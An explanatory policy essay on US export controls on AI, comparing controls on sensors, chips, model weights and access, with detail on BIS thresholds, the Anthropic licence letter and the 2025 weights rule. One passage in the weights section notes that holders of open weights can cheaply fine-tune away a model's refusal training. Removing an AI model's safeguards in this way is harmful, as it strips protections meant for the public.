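# Export controls on AI: whether to target sensors, chips, model weights or access

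## What export controls are and which parts of an AI system they can reach

An export control is a legal rule that requires a government licence to supply certain goods, software or technology to foreign buyers, or to supply them for certain uses. Governments use export controls mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, from rival states. The items that matter for artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The same chip, for example, can train a translation service or a targeting system. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. The United States has controlled sensors for decades and has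 tried controls on three other parts of AI systems since 2022, so most of the law on AI export controls is American.

A small drone that finds and strikes a vehicle with no pilot steering at the end illustrates the parts of an AI system. A thermal camera in its nose forms images from heat, so it can detect a warm engine at night. An onboard chip processes each image in a fraction of a second, without relying on a radio link that an enemy could jam. The chip runs a trained neural network that marks anything that looks like a vehicle. The network is a file of numbers, called weights, which its builders adjusted using many labelled images until it gave the right answers. They did this beforehand in a distant data centre, on chips far more powerful than the drone's, and may well have rented the computing time.

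A government can put a control at any of these points, each of which is a layer of the system. The camera belongs to the sensor layer. The chip layer includes both the processor on the drone and the large ones in the data centre. The file is the weights layer, and whoever holds it can run the model. The access layer covers remote access, which means using chips in a distant data centre over a network without owning them, and model access, which means using a running model through an app or programming interface without holding its weights. The drone's builders would be relying on model access if they had a commercial chatbot write their flight software.

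Export controls on different layers take effect at different stages. Every drone needs its own camera and chip, so a country that wants ten thousand drones has to keep buying both. Each version of the model is trained only once. The builders can then copy the file into ten thousand drones at almost no cost, and cutting off their access to the data centre doesn't stop them from using the version they already have.

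### How a control works

A licence requirement is weaker than a ban because the exporter can apply for permission. The decision depends on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published for that item and destination. An exporter should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, but has a real chance of approval under case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS can also attach conditions. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), sellers of Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat below the company's best, must identify the downstream users and restrict resale. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify much of this once the chips are in China.

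An export control is list-based when the need for a licence depends on what the item is. BIS publishes a list in which each entry has a classification number, and many entries set a technical threshold. For AI chips the key entry is 3A090, and the key measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 manages about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The strictest tier begins at 4,800, and Compute Law Blog lists the H100, the H200 and AMD's MI300X among the chips well above it. Computers that contain such chips have their own entry, so a buyer can't avoid the control by ordering a whole server.

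Export controls also depend on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and AI rules most often refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. For advanced chips, BIS considers where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered, as well as where the chips are being shipped. It therefore treats a Chinese firm's European subsidiary as Chinese.

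An end-use control depends instead on who the buyer is or what they will do with the item, so it can cover goods that no list entry describes. BIS can require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will be diverted to a military-intelligence user in certain countries. It also publishes an Entity List of organisations to which sales need a licence. The drone's chip may be an ordinary part far below 4,800, in which case only its use or its buyer could trigger a control. Such a control usually applies only if the seller has "knowledge", which in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability. A seller who has been told nothing and has seen nothing suspicious has not broken these rules.

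BIS often combines the two approaches. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes one example, a November 2026 rule. It requires a licence for listed chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. That is the combined TPP of about 760 H100s, or 760 H100-equivalents, the unit analysts use to add up different chips.

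Writing these controls into regulations takes time, but BIS can act faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect on receipt. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that BIS need not give notice or invite comments. BIS also does not publish the letters. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* reports that their use has grown in recent years. BIS often sends them before it issues a public rule. Nvidia and AMD received theirs in late August 2022, some weeks before the first chip rule, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that in October 2023 BIS told Nvidia that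 new limits applied at once, although the rule itself gave the industry 30 days.

The best-known letter went to the AI developer Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy them, according to a copy that Reuters saw. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters were already familiar in the chip trade and that only the breadth of this one was new. That seems right. The speed and secrecy of these letters help when the target is one shipment, but they leave outsiders guessing when it is a product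 with users all over the world.

The letter covered foreign employees because an export need not cross a border. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in Texas that shows a visiting foreign engineer the controlled design of a thermal detector has therefore exported the design. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses are exempt. The deemed export provision does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which has since become important in arguments over AI models.

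American export controls also cover some goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip is subject to the American regulations if it meets two conditions. The first is that the chip is the direct product of certain listed US technology or software, or that the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself such a product. The second is that the seller knows the chip is going to certain countries, or to a company with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. The seller must then check the chip's classification, destination, use and buyer to find out whether the sale needs a licence, as not every sale does. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some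 American equipment or design software, so the rules have a very wide reach for chips. Their reach is much narrower for products that foreign firms can build without American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.7 Published* exempts from export controls unclassified technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on, and posting on a public website is enough to qualify. The ordinary reading covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. However, some encryption software stays controlled after publication, as do computer files that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. BIS could try to add a similar exception for model weights.

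These tools easily fit the drone's camera and chips, since both are goods with specifications. They also fit weights fairly well, because sending a file abroad is a transfer of technology. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest match for export law among the things a government might want to control in a model. But as of early December 2026, the list has no entry for them. BIS created one in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

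Whether export controls cover remote access to a model is contested. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies still rely on those opinions. The letter to Anthropic, however, rested on the opposite view. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that view a stretch, because a user who sends a prompt gets an answer and never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Commerce could reply that users can copy some of the model's capability by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving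 object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not clearly have that power already.

BIS's November 2026 rule covers rented chips overseas without deciding whether renting is an export. It attaches the licence to the chips and makes the data centre's customers part of the test. This works when somebody ships chips to a foreign data centre or changes their use there. It works less well for a data centre in the United States, where no chip crosses a border, and the experts whom Tang and Tran consulted saw that as the harder legal problem.

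### Five tests for comparing the layers

Besides legal reach, the practical differences between parts of an AI system are whether a rule can define the item, whether officials can count it, whether only a few suppliers make it, whether it is hard to copy, and whether the dangerous capability depends on it.

An exporter has to be able to tell whether a rule applies. A chip's TPP can be worked out from its specification sheet, but weights are harder to describe. The January 2025 rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). That threshold measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. The drone's vehicle-finding network takes a tiny fraction of that computing to train, so the rule would not have covered it. Access to a running model is even harder to describe in a rule, because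 only some of the model's answers worry a government.

A licence for a thousand items means little unless someone can count them. Cameras and chips have serial numbers, so they can be counted. Companies that rent out computing power measure its use for billing, but a customer can split one large job among many small accounts. Some of Tang and Tran's experts reckoned that if a job can run across about ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be a tenth of the size of the job the government cares about. Many more harmless users would then face scrutiny.

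If only a handful of firms make an item, a government can watch them all. If comparable goods are on sale elsewhere, known as foreign availability, the control mostly shifts sales to other sellers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI is in the United States and China. That supply is highly concentrated, but China is also the main target of the American rules. The number of suppliers can also change. The United States long degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS.

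In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000, because the knowledge had spread anyway through academic publications and open-source software. Model weights are also easy to copy, since they are files and a copy works as well as the original. A leading chip is much harder to copy, because a rival who has one still needs a factory able to make more.

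Dependence is the first test to apply, because the other four show how well a control would hold, and even a control that holds perfectly is useless if the rival does not need the item. At noon the drone can find a vehicle with an ordinary daylight camera, so a control on thermal cameras would limit it only at night. Dependence can also be a reason to narrow a control, because an item that a weapon depends on may have millions of harmless uses. For that reason, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, from its November 2026 limits on data centres.

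### The main US steps since 2022

President Trump's Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so an "SI semiconductor" in a recent rule is an AI chip. The order does not cover statutes, and some agencies still use both terms on the same page.

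- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China under licence.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the technical thresholds for chips.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and the first control on model weights.
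- May 2025: On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule, two days before the date that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives for compliance with most of it.
- January 2026: BIS opened case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200 and comparable chips.
- June 2026: Commerce required a licence for foreign use of two Anthropic models on 12 June and withdrew the requirement on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.
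- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricted overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, added licence requirements for chips going to five more countries and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

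## The case for controlling chips

Supporters of chip controls argue that computing power is the one ingredient of AI that a government can reliably keep from a rival. The argument goes back to Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations who later advised the Biden White House on AI. His 2020 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. It described machine learning as the product of an "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. He thought Washington paid too much attention to data, and wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that summer that it should look at computing power instead. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he traced much of his conviction to a 2020 paper on scaling laws by researchers who later founded Anthropic. Scaling laws are measured patterns in which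 a model's errors on its training task, such as guessing the next word, fall along a smooth curve as the developer uses more computation in training. If the curve holds, whoever can buy the most computation has a good chance of building the best model.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung, Haydn Belfield and others, makes a general case for controlling chips. The computation used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips improve much more slowly, with computation per dollar doubling every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying far more chips, so a country that can't buy them in bulk should fall behind quickly.

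The researchers also argue that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms, because officials can find and count them, their holders can keep others from using them, and very few firms make them. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which takes a large building and a power connection that outsiders can usually see. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The researchers acknowledge that a government could hide a data centre underground, though nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer, and that spotting the building doesn't reveal what the chips inside are computing.

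Chips are needed to run AI models as well as to train them. One copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of users takes thousands. Nvidia estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing went on running models rather than training them. A rival who stole a model's weights would still need many chips to use the model widely.

The people who defended chip controls in 2025 and 2026 did so for different reasons. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called computing power the most effective American lever over AI worldwide, but added that restrictions alone would not be enough (CNAS, 2025). Phenomenal World (2025) reports that security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to call a loosening of the controls "a strategic misstep". *Toward a Global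 Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to control chips so that they can halt dangerous training runs anywhere, including at home. Buchanan makes the more modest claim that a lead in computing power buys time, and that "if we don't use that time, we get zero points". He also raises the worry that BIS has too little money to enforce such rules, but says the government should build its enforcement capacity instead of giving up the policy.

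### How BIS draws the line

TPP equals 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the 2 in the formula counts both operations. An H100 can do about 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is nearly the same. It is far slower on 32-bit numbers, and the result is only about 2,100. BIS uses the highest figure, so a manufacturer can't lower its chip's TPP by choosing a different number format.

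The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Within about a month, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing performance but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links and added one on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Baker McKenzie describes the change as a response to such workarounds.

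BIS also wanted to stop buyers from getting round a limit on TPP alone by ordering more, smaller chips, as Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would stay at about 19, and the strictest tier covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. BIS added a lower tier as well because, as Export Compliance Daily reported, chips just below the 2022 line were still useful for training AI with military applications.

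| Tier for data-centre chips | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just outside the controls, with a TPP of about 2,370 against a threshold of 2,400 and a density of about 2.9 against 3.2. Chipmakers will design chips to fall just below any published threshold, so it matters how much performance they must give up to do so. The A800 had a third less link speed than the A100. The H20 has about 85 per cent less TPP than the H100, so a buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100 on that measure.

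TPP and density don't account for memory. When a chip runs a trained model, its speed often depends on how fast it can read its memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. In April 2025, BIS sent a letter requiring a licence for H20 exports, and the administration agreed to let sales resume that summer. In January 2026, BIS added memory bandwidth to the limits below which it reviews sales to China case by case. Pillsbury (2026) gives those limits as a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls below both.

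Buchanan told ChinaTalk that with hindsight he would have used performance density from the start. That would have blocked sales of the A800 and H800, which Chinese buyers could order for about a year.

### Equipment and memory

Limits on chip sales stop working if the buyer can make equivalent chips. The 2022 rule therefore also restricted the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since widened those limits, mainly through its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published that December. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, note that BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time. For some of the listed companies, BIS also extended its jurisdiction to equipment that foreign firms make abroad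 with American technology.

The December 2024 controls were the first to cover high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and feed it data much faster than ordinary memory can. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A Chinese firm that made a good processor would still need these stacks to build a competitive AI chip. BIS set the threshold at 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of memory, and every stack then in production exceeded it.

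Memory makers also sell to chip designers who have their chips assembled in other countries, so BIS allowed some shipments without a licence. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site, and the site must confirm in writing that it sent the finished product back to that designer. These conditions give BIS a paper trail for each memory stack until it is packaged into a chip with its own TPP.

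Chipmaking equipment is harder to control than chips. Much of it can make both old and new kinds of chip, and BIS wanted to leave the trade in older chips alone. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception that permits limited exports to less advanced factories, and eight new "red flags" to warn sellers of suspicious orders. Whether a machine needs a licence can therefore depend on which building it is going to. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, told Buchanan that BIS lists one of a company's factories but not the one across the street, and that exports of chipmaking equipment roughly doubled after the controls began. Some of that increase may be stockpiling, since Chinese firms reportedly bought machines early in expectation of tighter rules. Buchanan answered that a more aggressive government could have used its jurisdiction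 over foreign-made goods to ban equipment sales to China outright, as it did with chips, instead of negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan. He would also have controlled high-bandwidth memory sooner. In his view, the argument for controlling chips was sound, but the government was too slow to apply it to equipment and memory. That criticism is fair, because a factory can go on using its machines for years after it buys them.

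### Five more countries and the chip factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) November 2026 rule deals with chips that reach Chinese companies through other countries. Besides limiting data centres, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries pose a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that buyers there might pass the chips on to someone barred from having them. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system.

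Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, don't need this licence as long as the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can fill a data centre in Malaysia with H100s, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply, even though the chips are equally easy to steal from either building. The exemption makes sense only if American ownership gives BIS something that local ownership doesn't, such as a parent company that it can fine and whose records it can demand. That assumption is reasonable, but the countries concerned may see the exemption as a subsidy for American firms.

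The other change concerns factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Instead of buying a finished chip, a Chinese company could design one and have a factory in Taiwan or South Korea make it. TSMC, the largest owner of such factories, had made large numbers of advanced chips that ended up with Huawei, the Chinese technology company. TPP is of limited help here because a factory receives a layout and has to rely on the customer's description of what the chip will do.

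The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires a factory that makes a logic chip with a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer to presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The factory can do this by showing that BIS has approved or authorised the chip's designer. It can also show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a number it estimates from the chip's area and the density of its circuits. The H100 has 80 billion. Either the factory or a packaging firm on BIS's approved list must package the chip and vouch for the count. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* gives higher limits of 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from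 2029, which allows for ordinary chips getting bigger.

The November 2026 rule closes the transistor-count route to many designers. It applies to any designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of the five countries or in a country that BIS already treats as a concern, such as China or Russia. Factories can now accept orders from such a designer only if the designer has approved or authorised status, or if BIS grants a licence. The aim, 이형두 reported in the Korean trade-press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia and splitting an AI chip into pieces that each fall under the limit.

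The burden falls on small designers, who had used the transistor count because they lacked approved status, and on the factories that served them. 이형두 counts 24 approved packaging firms worldwide, six of them Korean, including Samsung. An April rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) had already moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026, so a Singapore start-up relying on the transistor count had about six weeks left to apply. BIS could have lowered the limit to 10 billion transistors instead, but a determined front company would have split its chip into smaller pieces, and more honest customers would have failed the test. Checking who the designer is avoids both problems, but BIS must then work out who really owns a company in another country.

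### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has restricted computer exports by speed before. In the 1990s it required licences to sell fast computers to countries such as China, Russia and India, largely because it feared that their governments would use them to design nuclear weapons. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For civilian buyers in those countries, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. It rose to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years. Each time, ordinary computers were catching up with the old threshold. In 1999, for example, Apple advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a computer that the US government had classed as a weapon.

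The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eventually replaced the measure itself. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula rated systems made of cheap, widely available microprocessors as highly as specially built machines of much greater military value, partly because it counted operations on short numbers, which were of little use for weapons design. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more and gave vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. The threshold still kept rising, from 0.75 in 2006 to 70 by 2021. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records one increase that the United States had agreed with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty states that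 keep common control lists.

The same could happen to AI chips, and one consumer product has already crossed the control threshold, a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, went on sale within a week of the October 2022 rule with a TPP of about 5,300. The 2022 rule didn't cover the card because it had no fast links to other chips. Once BIS dropped that condition in 2023, selling the card to China required a licence, and Nvidia released a Chinese version with a TPP of about 4,700. If BIS keeps the threshold at 4,800, each new generation of gaming hardware will put more consumer products above it.

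There are two reasons to expect the controls to weaken more slowly this time than in the 1990s, when fast processors were a mass-market product and a buyer could wire many cheap machines together. The chips that train today's largest models need the newest factories and high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards don't use. BIS also treats chips designed or marketed for data centres more strictly than other chips.

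The other reason is that chip controls can help a government stay ahead of its rivals. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, distinguish between absolute and relative capability. Algorithms and hardware both improve, so the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling, and a control can only delay a rival from reaching it. But as long as bigger training runs produce better models, the best models will still come from the few who can afford the most computing. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead can therefore raise the control's threshold as the technology advances and lose little.

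A given nuclear weapons simulation needs a fixed amount of arithmetic, and eventually an ordinary computer could do it. Buchanan recalls that the government justified the 2022 controls partly by nuclear weapons and codebreaking, before it considered very powerful AI. The supercomputer controls are a good guide to what will happen with nuclear weapons design, but a worse guide to a race to build the strongest general model, because the amount of computing needed to compete grows every year.

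### Computing power as a proxy for danger

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, think the policy measures the wrong thing. The mirage in the title of their paper, *The LLM Mirage* (2026), is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing went into it. Officials adopted computing power because they could measure it and license it, and because scaling laws made it look decisive, but they never agreed on what counts as turning AI into a weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI cited chemical, biological and cyber threats, but a training run of more than 10^26 operations triggered its requirements. Gupta and Reddie argue that controlling computing power began as a proxy for controlling dangerous AI and gradually became the goal.

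They see two drawbacks. One is that dangerous systems can fall far below the threshold. They point to small military models that run on modest hardware, and to capable Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-R1, trained on chips the rules allowed. Heim and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2024. Their example was AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

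Gupta and Reddie conclude that a threshold with no stated harm behind it is also politically easy to bargain away. When Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it cited burdens on industry and relations with other countries. When the administration allowed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, its argument was again largely commercial. Officials didn't have to show that the danger had shrunk, because no one had defined it precisely enough to test.

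One proposal would base export thresholds on tests of what an AI system can do. A chemical weapons test would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, and a cyber test would measure how long it takes to write a working attack on sample software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would design the tests. Chipmakers would have to lend new hardware to the government for testing before they could get export licences.

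Defenders of chip controls reply that chips are the only part of the triad that can be licensed at a border. A customs officer can read a chip's specification sheet but can't inspect an algorithm or an intention, and Gupta and Reddie themselves accept that intent is hard to prove. Al Ramiah and colleagues call computing thresholds a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. They add that tests can find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, whereas a limit on computing applies before anyone knows what a model can do. The defenders' reply holds for data and algorithms but not for sensors, since thermal cameras also cross borders with specification sheets.

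The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Gupta and Reddie say they don't regard computing power as irrelevant, and their scheme still sets numerical thresholds for chips. If tests showed that a cluster of mid-range processors could find software vulnerabilities automatically, Commerce would have to update its thresholds at once. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want broad capability tests, to show when a threshold has gone out of date. The two sides disagree about how to choose the threshold and who has to justify changing it.

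Testing could also show that chip controls can't address some dangerous tasks. If a task needs only mid-range processors, the threshold would have to drop until it covered hardware that many firms make and millions of people own. BIS can control chips only because they have few suppliers, so the government would need another way to restrict that task. Tests would not have prevented the H200 sales, since a president can overrule a test as easily as a threshold, but they would have required the administration to name the capability it was prepared to let China have.

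## The case for controlling model weights

Chip controls make it slow and expensive for a rival to train a strong model, but a rival who obtains a finished model's weights has the whole result of the training without paying for the months of computing or the failed experiments behind it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of building the leading models multiplies by two to three and a half annually, so a leaked copy saves its recipient more each year. The holder still needs chips to run the model, but a few dozen may be enough for one copy.

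A developer that runs a model on its own servers can ban a customer or switch the model off, but it can't recall a copy of the weights. The holder of a copy can also undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues did this with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

A model's weights are small enough to move easily. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. A one-gigabit-per-second line would transfer them in a little over six hours. Storing each number in two bytes would double that time, and storing it in half a byte, as people often do to run models more cheaply, would halve it.

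### The control of January 2025

The only list-based control on weights so far was entry 4E091, which BIS created in the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered closed-weight models (those whose developers haven't published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at its theoretical peak would need 58 days for that much computation, and a real cluster would need considerably longer. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put the threshold at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule covered no existing model. BIS treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for performance. It had used the same threshold in September 2024, when it proposed that developers report their largest models to the government.

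Sending such weights anywhere in the world required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. The main exception was for companies headquartered in 18 trusted countries, such as Japan and Germany, which could receive the weights without a licence if they kept them outside China and other embargoed countries, in a facility that met BIS's security standards. The rule also let companies from the United States and the trusted countries share the weights with their permanent foreign employees, who would otherwise have needed a licence under the deemed export provision. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no such exemption at first. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Commerce added one for the company's foreign staff two weeks later.

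The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign companies produced abroad. It treated a foreign data centre full of controlled chips as a factory and the weights as its product. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold in France on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian customer.

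BIS left open-weight models out of its January 2025 rule. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes this to how the government then weighed their risks and benefits. Another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had advised in July 2024 against restricting the open-weight models then available. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence on open models, including how far they trailed closed ones, and compare it with set thresholds before deciding whether to change course. The exclusion had little effect in January 2025. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) notes that no known open-weight model had then been trained on more than 10^26 operations.

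The rule also exempted any closed model trained on fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If someone published the weights of a model as good as a closed one trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would in effect rise to that level. This was sensible, since there is little point in requiring an export license for a model when a rival can download an equally good one. It also meant the control could protect only the lead that closed models had over open ones.

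Companies can also build a closed model by training an open one further. BIS controlled the resulting model only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. This left room for ordinary customisation, since a company that started from an open model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations could add about 6.7 × 10^25, a third of the original run, before its private version needed a licence.

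The rule did not stop developers from publishing their weights, and the security guidelines expressly exempted intentional publication. An American company would have needed a licence to send its best model to one bank in Brazil, but could have posted the same file online for everyone. BIS was relying on commercial interest, since a company that has spent heavily on a closed model and sells access to it has good reason not to give it away. That reasoning is sound for companies that earn their money from their models, but weaker for those that earn it elsewhere, such as Meta, which has published the weights of its Llama models.

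BIS never enforced any of this. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Pillsbury describes companies having to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore a rule that was still in the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule. When BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026, it kept some other parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Dropping the control on weights was therefore a choice, not simply a by-product of undoing the Biden administration's work.

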